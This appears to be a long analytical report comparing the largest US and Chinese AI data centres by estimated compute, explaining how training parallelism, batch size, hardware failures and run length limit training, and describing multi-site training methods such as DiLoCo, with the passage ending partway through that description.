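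Epoch's projections have a mixed record. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast very closely that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100e in 2026, but expected the site to pass 1 GW of total power in February, several months too early. The June 2026 chart showed Prometheus reaching 1 million H100e in October, but at the end of November Epoch put it at 770,000. The chart also showed a data centre in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, opening in mid-November with 990,000 H100e, but two weeks later the site was not among Epoch's top five. The later entries in the series, such as 2 million H100e at a Google site in October 2027 and 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion in January 2028, are best read as construction plans.

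These figures are all for whole sites, and the clusters inside them may be smaller. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor all use Colossus 2. The filing also describes the second group of 110,000 chips as its own cluster. If each such group has a separate network, the clusters that opened first have about 278,000 H100e each, a quarter of the site's capacity in June. xAI's *Our gigafactory* does claim that Colossus 1 has 200,000 GPUs "in a single interconnected cluster", although another line on the same page gives the number as 180,000.

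### The largest sites in China

The largest Chinese site in Epoch's database is a campus in Ulanqab that belongs to VNET, a data-centre operator. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists it at 221 MW and 123,000 H100e, assuming Ascend 910C chips. Epoch estimates that one building opened in July 2025 and three more by December, allowing three months to install equipment after each building's structure was completed. Epoch names ByteDance as the owner and user of the chips, but labels both as speculative. VNET says only that the campus is oriented towards large language models and handles requests related to training.

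Huawei's site at Horinger, near Hohhot, is smaller, but the evidence for it is better. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives it 170 MW and 81,000 H100e in three buildings, the third of which opened in August 2026. Epoch inferred that buildings were running when satellite images showed the coloured smears that moving fans produce, or in one case cars parked in front. Ben Cottier's report for Epoch, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published on 6 November, puts Horinger at 7 per cent of Colossus 2. Xataka's account of the report gives about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. It also mentions two checks on the cooling estimate of 286 MW for four buildings: a 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators.

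Epoch lowers its figure for Horinger by multiplying each building's capacity by about 76 per cent, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding development zone. Without this adjustment, the estimate would be about 107,000 H100e, or nearly 10 per cent of the figure for Colossus 2 in Cottier's report. The adjustment is reasonable if Huawei fills its racks at the same rate as its neighbours, but Huawei makes the chips and may well have filled its own site first.

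Both Chinese sites are still growing. If VNET keeps to its previous pace, another building at Ulanqab should open by the end of 2026, and Epoch projects 388,000 H100e there in the second half of 2027. Horinger's next building should bring it to 104,000 H100e in December 2026, and the following one should bring it to 141,000 in early 2028. Another Huawei campus, at Wuhu in eastern China, may have overtaken Horinger by then, with a projected 151,000 in December 2027.

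Chinese companies have announced much larger facilities. China Daily's *World's largest AI computing facility completed in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports that the energy company Envision has finished a campus in Ulanqab designed for up to a million accelerators and a million PFLOPS. That would be about 500,000 H100e in 8-bit arithmetic, four times as much as VNET's site. But this is the campus's design capacity, and filling it would take two-thirds of the AI chips that Epoch expects Huawei to produce in 2026. DeepSeek's plan to install at least 160,000 Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia (TechNode, 2026) also depends on Huawei's production.

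Electricity data make it unlikely that Ulanqab has a site as large as Colossus 2 that Epoch has missed. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the city's internet data services used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, an average of about 0.9 GW. After allowing for cooling and idle time, that suggests about 1 GW of IT capacity. If all of it ran Ascend 910Cs, the city would have roughly half a million H100e, about a third of Colossus 2. Any single site would probably have much less, because the city had attracted 84 data-centre projects by the end of 2025. Other regions have had less scrutiny. Epoch's database covers an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI compute and consists mostly of American sites, though Epoch accepts smaller sites abroad to make its coverage more balanced.

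### Sites abroad

The largest site that Chinese developers use may be outside China. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* describes a campus in Johor, Malaysia, with an estimated 584,000 H100e, nearly five times VNET's. Epoch assumes it contains Nvidia H100s and B300s. The 584,000 figure is partly a projection. In January 2026, six buildings with 282,000 H100e appeared to be operating, and Epoch expected four more to open by October because they looked mostly complete in the spring.

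Epoch lists the owner of the chips as unknown and names no user. Some circumstantial evidence suggests a Chinese connection. DayOne used to be the international arm of GDS, a Chinese data-centre company, and took its present name in January 2025, according to Data Center Map's *DayOne Nusajaya Tech Park Campus*. ByteDance is among the companies spending billions of dollars on data centres in Johor, as *Malaysia's Data Center Boom* reports, but so is Microsoft. None of this shows who runs jobs at Nusajaya, or whether one customer has the whole campus. Oracle has a smaller site at Batam in Indonesia, with about 84,000 H100e, and Epoch names no user there either.

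### The two ratios side by side

The table gives Epoch's latest estimates. Those for Nusajaya and the Chinese sites depend on assumptions about chip type.

| Site | H100e | IT power | Users | Next projected step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, US | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,824,000 in early 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene, US | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | OpenAI | – |
| New Carlisle, US | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | Anthropic | 1,700,000 in 2028 |
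| VNET Ulanqab, China | 123,000 | 221 MW | ByteDance (speculative) | 388,000 in late 2027 |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 81,000 | 170 MW | None listed | 104,000 in December 2026 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, China | 32,000 | 169 MW | Alibaba (likely) | – |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 282,000 in January; 584,000 expected by October | 473 MW when complete | Unknown | – |

By the early November estimate, Colossus 2, the American site, was 9 times as large as VNET's site and 14 times as large as Huawei's. By the higher estimate from the end of that month, it was 12 and 18 times as large, respectively. The ratio to VNET's site is the right one for comparing the largest site in each country, because Huawei's is only the second largest in China.

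The twelvefold gap combines a 5.6-fold difference in electrical power with a 2.1-fold difference in how much computing the chips do per watt. With as much power as Colossus 2 but no better chips, VNET's site would still have less than half as much compute.

The United States has about seven times as much total compute inside its borders as China does, so it seems to lead by more in its largest site than in its total. But the difference is within the range of error. If VNET's true power is within a factor of 1.4 of the estimate, the site ratio could be from about 9 to 17. The ratio would be about 6 if the site has B300s instead of Ascends, and about 35 if it has H20s.

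The comparison also changes if it counts all the chips Chinese companies use, including those outside China. The American lead in total compute is then at most six to one. If a single Chinese company used all of Nusajaya, a data centre in Malaysia, the site ratio would be 2.5 to one with the expected October capacity, or about five to one with the January capacity. Who uses Nusajaya therefore affects this ratio more than any technical uncertainty about VNET's site except its chip type.

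### Is China's compute more fragmented?

Another way to compare the two countries is to ask what share of its total compute each has in its largest site. This uses the same information as the two ratios, because

$$\frac{\text{US share in largest site}}{\text{Chinese share in largest site}} = \frac{\text{ratio of largest sites}}{\text{ratio of totals}}$$

China is more fragmented on this test whenever the site ratio is higher than the ratio of national totals. Calculating the shares requires national totals for the same dates as the sites. The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. For September 2026, all tracked sites in Globaia's copy of Epoch's data add up to 13.9 million H100e. Epoch estimated that this was 44 per cent of the world's compute, so the world total was about 32 million. The table applies Epoch's split by location (72 per cent in the United States and 10 per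 cent in China) to both dates.

| | End of 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest US site | 470,000 H100e | 1,112,000 H100e |
| Share of US total | 3.3% | 4.9% |
| Largest Chinese site | 123,000 H100e | 123,000 H100e |
| Share of Chinese total | 6.2% | 3.9% |
| Ratio of largest sites | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| Ratio of totals | 7.2 | 7.2 |

The September world total is very uncertain because Epoch's coverage could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 79 per cent. An error in that total would change both countries' shares by the same proportion, so it would not affect the comparison between them.

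At the end of 2025, China's largest site held about twice as large a share of national compute as the largest American site did. By September 2026, China's share was slightly smaller than the American one. The geography of Chinese compute probably didn't change much in those nine months. The size of the largest American site more than doubled, while Epoch's estimate for VNET's site stayed the same because no new building had opened there by May, the date of Epoch's latest satellite image.

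Large sites open one building at a time, so the ratio of the largest US site's compute to the largest Chinese site's changes in jumps. If VNET's next building is the average size of those still to come, it will add about 53,000 H100e and lower the late-November ratio from 12 to about 8. If Epoch's projections hold, the ratio will be about 5 when VNET's campus reaches 388,000 H100e in late 2027, then rise back above 9 when Hyperion opens a few months later.

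Counting rented chips makes China look even less fragmented. If one Chinese company had all of Nusajaya's January capacity, that site would have accounted for about 10 per cent of ChinaTalk's total for China, which includes compute abroad.

The largest site is a narrow measure, since a country could have one big site and thousands of tiny ones. The United States has at least five sites with more than 750,000 H100e, each over six times as large as VNET's. The three Chinese sites in the table add up to 236,000 H100e, about 7 per cent of the estimated total inside China in September. The rest could be in many small data centres or in a moderate number of large ones that Epoch AI has not found. Epoch AI thinks it has probably missed few sites larger than the ones it lists, but that judgement is about the largest sites in the world, and a Chinese site could be twice the size of VNET's and still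 be far smaller than those.

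## Why does training one model need tightly connected chips?

Training a large model takes hundreds of thousands of short steps, and in every step the chips have to exchange results before any of them can go on to the next. The exchange takes little time over fast links, but over slow ones the chips spend much of each step waiting, so ten clusters of 50,000 chips are usually less useful for training one model than a single cluster of 500,000.

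### One training step

A step starts with a batch, a sample of text that often contains millions of tokens. The training software keeps several identical copies of the model, called replicas, each on its own group of chips, and gives every replica a share of the batch. The chips run the text forward through the model's layers to get its predictions, then work backward to calculate the gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's errors. Next, the replicas add up their gradients, an operation called an all-reduce, and use the total to update their parameters. They all make the same update, so they start the next step identical.

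Meta's largest Llama 3 model shows how fast this cycle is. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,384 H100s, with batches that grew to 16 million tokens. By the formula *C* ≈ 6*NT*, a batch of that size needed about 3.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Each chip managed about 400 trillion FLOP/s, so a step took about six seconds. Meta's schedule allowed for 1.2 million steps.

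Because every replica waits for the all-reduce, one slow chip delays all the others. In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took records of 3,079 ByteDance training jobs from early 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs, and simulated how long each would have taken if no chip had lagged behind. Of these jobs, 42.5 per cent were at least 10 per cent slower than in the simulation, and the worst wasted 45 per cent of their chips' time. Software that divided the work unevenly, for example by giving some chips longer texts than others, caused delays more often than broken machines, which were rarely to blame. Larger jobs did not lose more time than smaller ones, so slow chips may not be much of an argument against big clusters, though only 3.6 per cent of the jobs used 5,000 GPUs or more.

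### Four ways to divide the work

Splitting the batch among replicas is called data parallelism. Developers combine it with other methods because a large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes four methods, which differ mainly in how often the chips have to communicate.

In data parallelism, chips exchange gradients once per step. Each chip receives about two numbers for every parameter it holds, which is a large volume, but the software can avoid most of the delay by starting to send the gradients of the last layers while the chips are still calculating those of the earlier ones.

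Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a few consecutive layers. One group passes its intermediate results, or activations, to the next, which requires little data. The drawback is that the later groups have nothing to do until the first results reach them. To shorten the wait, the software cuts the batch into microbatches and feeds them in one after another. With *P* groups and *m* microbatches, the simplest schedule leaves each chip idle for this share of the time:

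$$\text{idle share} = \frac{P-1}{P-1+m}$$

With 16 groups and 16 microbatches, this is 48 per cent. With 64 microbatches it falls to 19 per cent, and better schedules can remove nearly all of it.

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within a layer across several chips, so that they work on the same multiplication. The chips have to combine their partial results after every one or two multiplications, and they usually can't do any other work until that is finished.

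Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to one or a few of them. If the experts are on different chips, activations have to travel between chips in every layer.

The table applies formulas from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) to a hypothetical model with 384 billion parameters in 120 layers. It assumes batches of 16 million tokens and Llama 3's layout of 128 replicas, each with 16 pipeline groups of eight chips. The expert row assumes a mixture-of-experts model of the same width and depth, with its experts spread across 64 chips. The last column gives the transfer time over links of 50 gigabytes per second, the speed of Llama 3's network between servers.

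| Method | When chips communicate | Data received per chip per step | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Once per step | 12 GB | 0.24 s |
| Pipeline parallelism | Between groups of layers | 1.2 GB | 0.02 s |
| Tensor parallelism | Several times in every layer | 131 GB | 2.6 s |
| Expert parallelism | In every layer | 9 GB for each expert a token uses | 0.18 s per expert |

The arithmetic in each step would take 5.6 seconds at Llama 3's speed, so the 2.6-second delay from tensor parallelism over the ordinary network would lengthen the step by almost half. *LatentMoE* (2026) reports that the links in Nvidia's GB200 supernode carry 900 gigabytes per second in each direction. At that speed, the delay would fall to 0.15 seconds.

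Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism inside a server or supernode. Expert parallelism belongs there too if each token uses many experts. With eight experts per token, as in one model that *LatentMoE* analyses, the transfer time in the table would rise to about 1.5 seconds. *LatentMoE* spreads the experts over 64 chips to keep this traffic on the fast links. *Piper* (2026) measured the same kind of exchange on 2 to 64 GPUs and found that it slows sharply once it involves more than one server. This is one reason Huawei and Nvidia are building larger supernodes.

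Pipeline and data parallelism can use slower links, so Meta has been able to build clusters that extend over several neighbouring buildings. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that a message between buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on about 98,000 H100s in four buildings. Each replica's 8,192 chips were kept close together, so only the gradient exchange had to cross between buildings. Whether a cluster can extend to another city depends on how much slower or less frequent the gradient exchange can be.

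### How long a run takes

If the links between chips are good enough, the length of a training run is its training FLOP divided by the product of the number of chips, their peak speed and their utilisation.

Developers usually report utilisation as a share of the chip's 16-bit speed, which for an H100 is 989 trillion FLOP/s according to *Mecellem Models* (2026). The calculation below therefore counts each H100e as 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, about half the 8-bit speed that defines the unit. The training run in the calculation uses 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, ten times the largest that Epoch AI knew of when it wrote about data movement.

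| Site | H100e | Days at 35% utilisation | Days at 20% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 204 | 357 |
| VNET Ulanqab | 123,000 | 134 | 235 |
| Colossus 2 (June 2026) | 1,100,000 | 15 | 26 |

For a large training run by an experienced developer, 35 per cent of the chips' peak speed is a reasonable assumption. Llama 3 achieved 38 to 43 per cent. In Meta's later test, each H100 did about 450 trillion FLOP/s, or 45 per cent of its peak. The interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues expect would reduce this to about 36 per cent.

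Some recent runs have done much worse. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21 per cent on Nvidia's B300s, or 18 per cent counting the slow steps after each restart. The small models in *Mecellem Models* reached only about 20 per cent on H100s.

A training run with low utilisation can still be efficient. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a mixture-of-experts model can need far less arithmetic than an ordinary model to reach the same quality, but the chips usually do that arithmetic more slowly. If it needed a third of the arithmetic and ran at half the speed, it would finish in two-thirds of the chip-hours. Comparing two developers' utilisation is therefore informative only if their models are similar.

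The calculation treats each site as one cluster working on one job, although Colossus 2 has several users and may have several networks. It assumes that Huawei's chips achieve the same utilisation as Nvidia's, and it leaves out the experiments before the run and any reinforcement learning after it. The most important simplification for comparing large and small clusters is the assumption that utilisation stays the same however many chips take part.

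### The limit on batch size

Adding chips to a run is easiest if the batch grows too, because each new replica then has a full share of text to work on. But a larger batch is useful only up to a point. Its purpose is to give a more accurate gradient, and once the gradient is accurate enough, averaging over more text changes it very little. The critical batch size is roughly where these diminishing returns set in. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula from earlier work for the progress that one step makes with a batch of *b* tokens:

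$$\text{progress} = \frac{\text{maximum progress}}{1 + b_{\text{crit}}/b}$$

At the critical batch size, a training step makes half the maximum progress possible with any batch size. Doubling the batch from there increases the progress by only a third. A developer who doubles the number of chips at this point and gives the new ones extra text therefore speeds up the run by at most a third. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) concludes that the largest batch a cluster can handle may not be the best one to use.

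*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that the critical batch size starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off as training continues. Starting with small batches and enlarging them later let a model with a billion parameters match the quality of its original run in 43 per cent fewer steps. Meta also enlarged its batches while training Llama 3, from 4 million tokens to 8 million and then 16 million.

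The critical batch size also grows with the amount of training text, though more slowly. *Power Lines* (2025) cites an experiment on a model with 302 million parameters that gave

$$b_{\text{crit}} = 22.91 \times D^{0.47}$$

where *D* is the total number of training tokens. Doubling the text therefore raises the critical batch size by about 39 per cent.

A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. The 15-day run on Colossus 2, at 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, would then produce a model with about 2 trillion parameters from 41 trillion tokens. This formula gives a critical batch size of about 57 million tokens for that run, so training would take about 710,000 steps. Each step would last 25 seconds at Horinger, 16 seconds at Ulanqab and 1.8 seconds at Colossus 2. With Llama 3's batches of 16 million tokens, Colossus 2 would have to complete a step every half second. These figures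 are very approximate, since the formula comes from a model several thousand times smaller.

### Communication in larger clusters

Shorter steps leave less time for communication. The replicas still have to exchange gradients for all 2 trillion parameters, whether the step lasts 25 seconds or less than two. If the batch stays the same size, each replica also has fewer microbatches to keep its pipeline full.

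Meta saw a mild version of this when it doubled Llama 3's cluster from 8,192 to 16,384 chips without enlarging the batch. Each replica's share of the batch fell from 32 sequences of text to 16, and utilisation fell from 43 to 41 per cent. Based on the per-chip speeds Meta reports, twice as many chips did about 1.86 times as much work per second. That loss is small, but in June Colossus 2 had nearly seventy times as much computing power as the larger Llama 3 cluster.

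Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled the theoretically best way to divide a training run among H100s, accounting for data movement inside and between the chips. For a three-month run, Epoch AI estimates that utilisation starts to fall steeply at about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. Above 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, the run becomes impossible however much is spent, because the messages in each step would take too long to arrive even if the volume of data were no problem. The lower threshold depends heavily on batch size, and rises to 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP if the critical batch size grows as fast as *D*<sup>0.47</sup>.

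No known site is close to these limits. At 35 per cent utilisation, doing 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in three months would take about 7 million H100s, nearly five times the capacity of Colossus 2 in November 2026. But this applies to a model with around 15 trillion parameters, large enough to keep all those chips busy. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph point out that adding chips without enlarging the model or batch eventually makes communication the bottleneck. Their assumptions are also optimistic, so utilisation could start to fall earlier in practice.

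Colossus 2 would therefore probably need more than 15 days for the run in the example. Its owner would do better to use only some of the chips for that run, or to train a larger model on all of them. When a smaller cluster can also train the model, the larger cluster's speed advantage is less than the ratio of their sizes.

### Failures

The more chips a training run uses, the more often one of them fails, and in ordinary training a single failure stops all of them. The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state. After a failure, it replaces the faulty machine, reloads the last checkpoint and repeats any work done since it was saved.

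Llama 3's training had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Meta traced 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Because restarts were quick, the chips still spent more than 90 per cent of the elapsed time on useful training. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a share of 97 per cent for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs, and Salpekar and colleagues report 95 to 97 per cent for a job on about 32,000. The time lost to failures is evidently manageable at this scale.

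Failures become a serious problem at 100,000 GPUs because they happen more often and restarting takes longer. Salpekar and colleagues found that setting up the connections between chips takes 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000. They estimated that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes and need 10 minutes to recover from each, leaving only 44 per cent of the time for training.

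Their solution is to let the other replicas keep working while the faulty one restarts. In the test on 98,000 GPUs, they deliberately shut down one of the 12 replicas. The whole system stopped for about three minutes in total, and the other 11 replicas could work through the rest of the recovery. They calculated that this would raise effective training time to 80 per cent. The evidence for this method is still limited, since they were able to run only one short test at full scale. They checked its effect on model quality with 256 GPUs and much smaller models, and found no lasting harm.

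The estimate of a failure every 18 minutes may be too pessimistic. The job on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. With eight GPUs per server, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every 50 minutes at that rate, or every 30 minutes at Llama 3's rate. Even with ordinary 10-minute restarts, effective training time would then be 67 to 80 per cent. Larger clusters may fail more often per server, but for a well-run system of this size, two-thirds is probably closer to the truth than 44 per cent.

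The number of failures depends on how many chips a cluster has rather than their combined speed, so faster chips provide the same computing power with fewer failures. Colossus 2 had about 440,000 chips in June. VNET's site would have about 160,000 if it uses Ascend 910Cs, as Epoch assumes. Colossus 2 had nine times as much computing power as VNET's site would have, with fewer than three times as many chips that could fail.

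Newer chips can be less reliable, however. *Leto* (2026) cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as the older A100s, possibly because they have more memory. Many failures don't require new hardware. In 19 large jobs at ByteDance, restarting on the same machines fixed 22.7 per cent of failures.

### Why developers don't train for years

Training for longer can make up for a small cluster, but only until later runs with better chips and methods overtake it. In 2022, Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* estimated how long a run can last before that happens.

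A simple model shows how the limit arises. Suppose a developer has to finish by a fixed date, and that chips and methods together improve by a factor of *g* each year. Starting earlier gives the run more time but commits it to older technology. A run of *L* years then achieves an amount of effective training proportional to

$$L \times g^{-L}$$

which is greatest when *L* = 1/ln *g*. Epoch AI more recently estimated that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, and that the computing speed a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.35. Multiplying these gives *g* ≈ 4.05 and a best length of 8.6 months, the same as Epoch's own median estimate. Epoch's range is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

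The longest a training run should last depends heavily on what one expects to improve. In 2022, *The longest training run* put the limit at 3.55 years if only hardware improved, 1.22 years if methods improved too, and 2.5 months if budgets also kept growing. Epoch now gives less weight to growing budgets, since a developer can add new chips during a run. Chinese developers who cannot buy better chips have less reason to wait for them. If only methods improve, the formula gives a best run length of about 11 months for these developers.

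Developers can also adopt some improvements without starting training again. In Wan and colleagues' records of ByteDance's training jobs, 17 per cent of all incidents were deliberate stops to change the code or data. Restarts split one job on 1,000 GPUs into 28 runs in ten days, and its utilisation rose as engineers improved the software. This somewhat weakens the case for short training runs, although a developer can't easily change the basic design of a half-trained model.

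Commercial pressure may matter more than any of this. The post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tested Epoch AI's model against actual runs. In a reply, a defender of the model accepted that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but still expected runs to last about a year at most. Runs have rarely lasted more than six months, according to Epoch AI. If they keep getting longer at the recent rate, they will reach 8.6 months around May 2027.

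Because the length of a run is limited, the size of a cluster limits how large a run it can complete. In 8.6 months at 35 per cent utilisation, Horinger could do about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, Ulanqab about 1 × 10<sup>27</sup> and Colossus 2, at its June size, about 9 × 10<sup>27</sup>. A run of 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would take Colossus 2 about five months and Ulanqab nearly four years. To finish that run in a reasonable time, a developer at Ulanqab would need many more chips, either on the same campus or at other sites that could join the run.

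## Can one model be trained across several data centres?

Developers have already trained large models across more than one data centre, though they have said little about how many sites took part or how far apart they were. They can do this in three ways. Synchronous training keeps all sites on the same training step and needs very fast links between them. With periodic merging, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the copies are combined, which works over much slower links. In distributed reinforcement learning, remote chips generate attempts at problems while a central cluster updates the model.

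### Bandwidth and distance

Synchronous training over long distances has to use data parallelism, with one gradient exchange per step. Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion parameters and each step takes 20 seconds. At two bytes per parameter, each site has 16 terabits (Tb) of gradients to send to the other, so the link has to carry

$$\frac{10^{12} \times 16 \text{ bits}}{20 \text{ s}} = 0.8 \text{ Tb/s}$$

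in each direction. This spreads the transfer over the whole step. The final gradients only become available near the end of a step, so in practice a developer would want a faster link. Finishing the exchange in one second would take 16 Tb/s. With *M* sites in a ring, the volume each one sends rises by a factor of 2(*M* − 1)/*M*, which is 1.75 for eight sites.

If the sites merge their copies only every 100 steps, they have 2,000 seconds to send the same 16 Tb, so 8 gigabits per second (Gb/s) is enough. Home internet connections are still far too slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* puts the typical home upload speed at around 60 megabits per second. At that speed, a single exchange would take three days.

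Distance matters much less than bandwidth. Light travels through glass at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* assumes a delay of 5 microseconds per kilometre. A round trip between sites 2,000 km apart therefore takes 20 milliseconds, or 0.1 per cent of a 20-second training step.

The same delay would rule out tensor parallelism between sites. For a model with 120 layers and four exchanges per layer, it would add at least 4.8 seconds to every microbatch. Each site therefore has to hold at least one complete replica of the model, which sets a minimum size for a useful site.

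### What developers have disclosed

The public evidence about Google is mostly second-hand. SemiAnalysis reported that Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra across several data centres, but Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that the number of sites and the distances between them are unclear. For Gemini 2.5, Epoch AI says Google used data parallelism across several nearby buildings. Epoch guessed the size of the run and calculated that it would have needed between 2 and 20 pods of 8,960 TPUs for 100 days. It suspects these were in two to four buildings, possibly all on Google's campus at New Albany, Ohio, which would mean the run used several data centres at one site.

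Google has more to gain than most companies from connecting its campuses, because many of them are mid-sized. In the data behind Epoch AI's June chart, Google's sites at Omaha, Papillion, Council Bluffs and Lincoln, all within roughly 100 km of one another, total about 510,000 H100e, and its three sites around Columbus, Ohio, total about 520,000. None of the seven sites has more than 220,000. It is not publicly known whether Google has networked either group for a single training run.

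OpenAI has been more explicit, confirming that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5, according to *Multicluster training*, a page of technical notes. The page also quotes an OpenAI paper on power supply, according to which a single job can fill "multiple datacenters in the same grid". An electricity grid can cover several states, so this gives little indication of how far apart the data centres are. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives GPT-4.5 as its example of one developer using many locations, and xAI's Grok 3 as its example of training in one place.

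In one test, NVIDIA trained its 340-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4 across two data centres about 1,000 km apart. Each data centre kept its own full set of the optimiser's records (running averages used to update the parameters), so these didn't have to cross the link between the sites. The software also split the gradients into chunks and exchanged them while the chips were still calculating.

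Microsoft has described the links between its data centres, but it has not named a model trained over them. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* reports that the company connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) mentions more than 120,000 new "fiber miles" laid in a year, and its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the cables are dedicated to AI traffic. Telecoms companies usually count each strand of a cable separately, so the new routes may be far shorter than 120,000 miles. *Multicluster training* quotes a claim that the network supports up to 400 terabits, presumably per second.

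Microsoft announced the connection between its Wisconsin and Atlanta sites in November 2025, and a Microsoft manager quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"* spoke in the present tense of "a network of sites supporting that one job". But Epoch AI estimates that the Wisconsin site had no AI chips in operation until some time between late January and mid-April 2026. If that is right, the two sites could not have been training a model together at the time of the announcement.

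Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta sites could probably train one model together now. Epoch AI put Wisconsin at 450,000 H100e in April and expected Atlanta to reach 740,000 in June, or about 1.2 million in total. If they trained the 2-trillion-parameter model from the previous section with batches of 57 million tokens, at 35 per cent utilisation, they would complete a step in about 1.6 seconds and have 32 Tb of gradients to exchange. At 400 Tb/s, the exchange would take 80 milliseconds, plus about 11 for the signal to travel there and back. Even if none of the transfer overlapped with computation, it would lengthen each step by only 5 or 6 per cent. This assumes that the full 400 Tb/s is available between these two sites, which Microsoft has not said.

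### A ten-gigawatt run over 23 sites

Epoch AI has also estimated what a much larger synchronous run would require. Its hypothetical network uses 4,800 km of fibre to link data centres beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each plant with roughly 300 to 800 MW to spare. Together the data centres would draw 10 GW and hold about 51,000 of Nvidia's 72-chip servers, or roughly 9.3 million H100e, six times as many as Colossus 2. In 100 days, they could do 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, a hundred times as much as xAI used for Grok 4, the largest run Epoch knew of at the time.

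The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run would need about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. Epoch wanted communication to add no more than 5 per cent to the training time, even if none of it overlapped with computation, so it allowed a quarter of a second for each exchange. The gradients come to about 1.15 petabits. Links of 6 petabits per second (Pb/s) would carry them in 190 milliseconds, and the signal delay would add another 24 milliseconds.

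No such network is publicly known to exist. Its links would have 15 times the capacity claimed for Microsoft's entire AI network, but Epoch estimates that it would cost only $410 million, with $290 million for the fibre and $120 million for switches. The data centres would cost about $90 billion and the servers about $150 billion. The network might well cost more than Epoch estimates. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, told Transformer that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies. Those deals presumably pay for much more than one training network, but even $10 billion would add only about 4 per cent to Epoch's estimate of the total cost.

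The result is more sensitive to the batch size. Epoch's figure of 1.1 billion tokens is an extrapolation from much smaller runs. The formula used in the previous section would give about 360 million for the same amount of text. Each step would then last only 1.5 seconds, and the same exchange would lengthen the run by about 14 per cent. Tripling the bandwidth would cut this to about 6 per cent and cost roughly $300 million more at Epoch's prices. A smaller critical batch size would therefore make the run more difficult but change its total cost very little.

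Epoch argues that developers would split a training run mainly to get enough electricity. Requests to connect more than 200 MW to the grid take over 55 months to process, and utilities are wary of building for a single large customer that might go bankrupt. But long links can fail, interstate cables need many permits, and future training methods might need faster communication than separate sites could provide. Epoch expected developers to prefer single sites up to about 1 GW and to split runs above 10 GW. Colossus 2 and New Carlisle have since passed 1 GW of IT power, so developers have been able to grow single sites a little beyond the size Epoch expected them to prefer.

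### Training apart and merging

Periodic merging avoids the need for a special network. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced at Google DeepMind. It uses two optimisers, rules for turning gradients into changes to the parameters. An inner optimiser works within each site and an outer one combines the sites' results:

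1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ<sub>start</sub>.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own share of the text for *H* steps. The inner optimiser is AdamW, the usual choice for language models.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters, θ<sub>m</sub>, from the starting ones. The average of these differences over all *M* sites is called the outer gradient:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta_{\text{start}} - \theta_m\right)$$

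4. The outer optimiser uses Δ to update the starting parameters, and every site begins the next round from the result.

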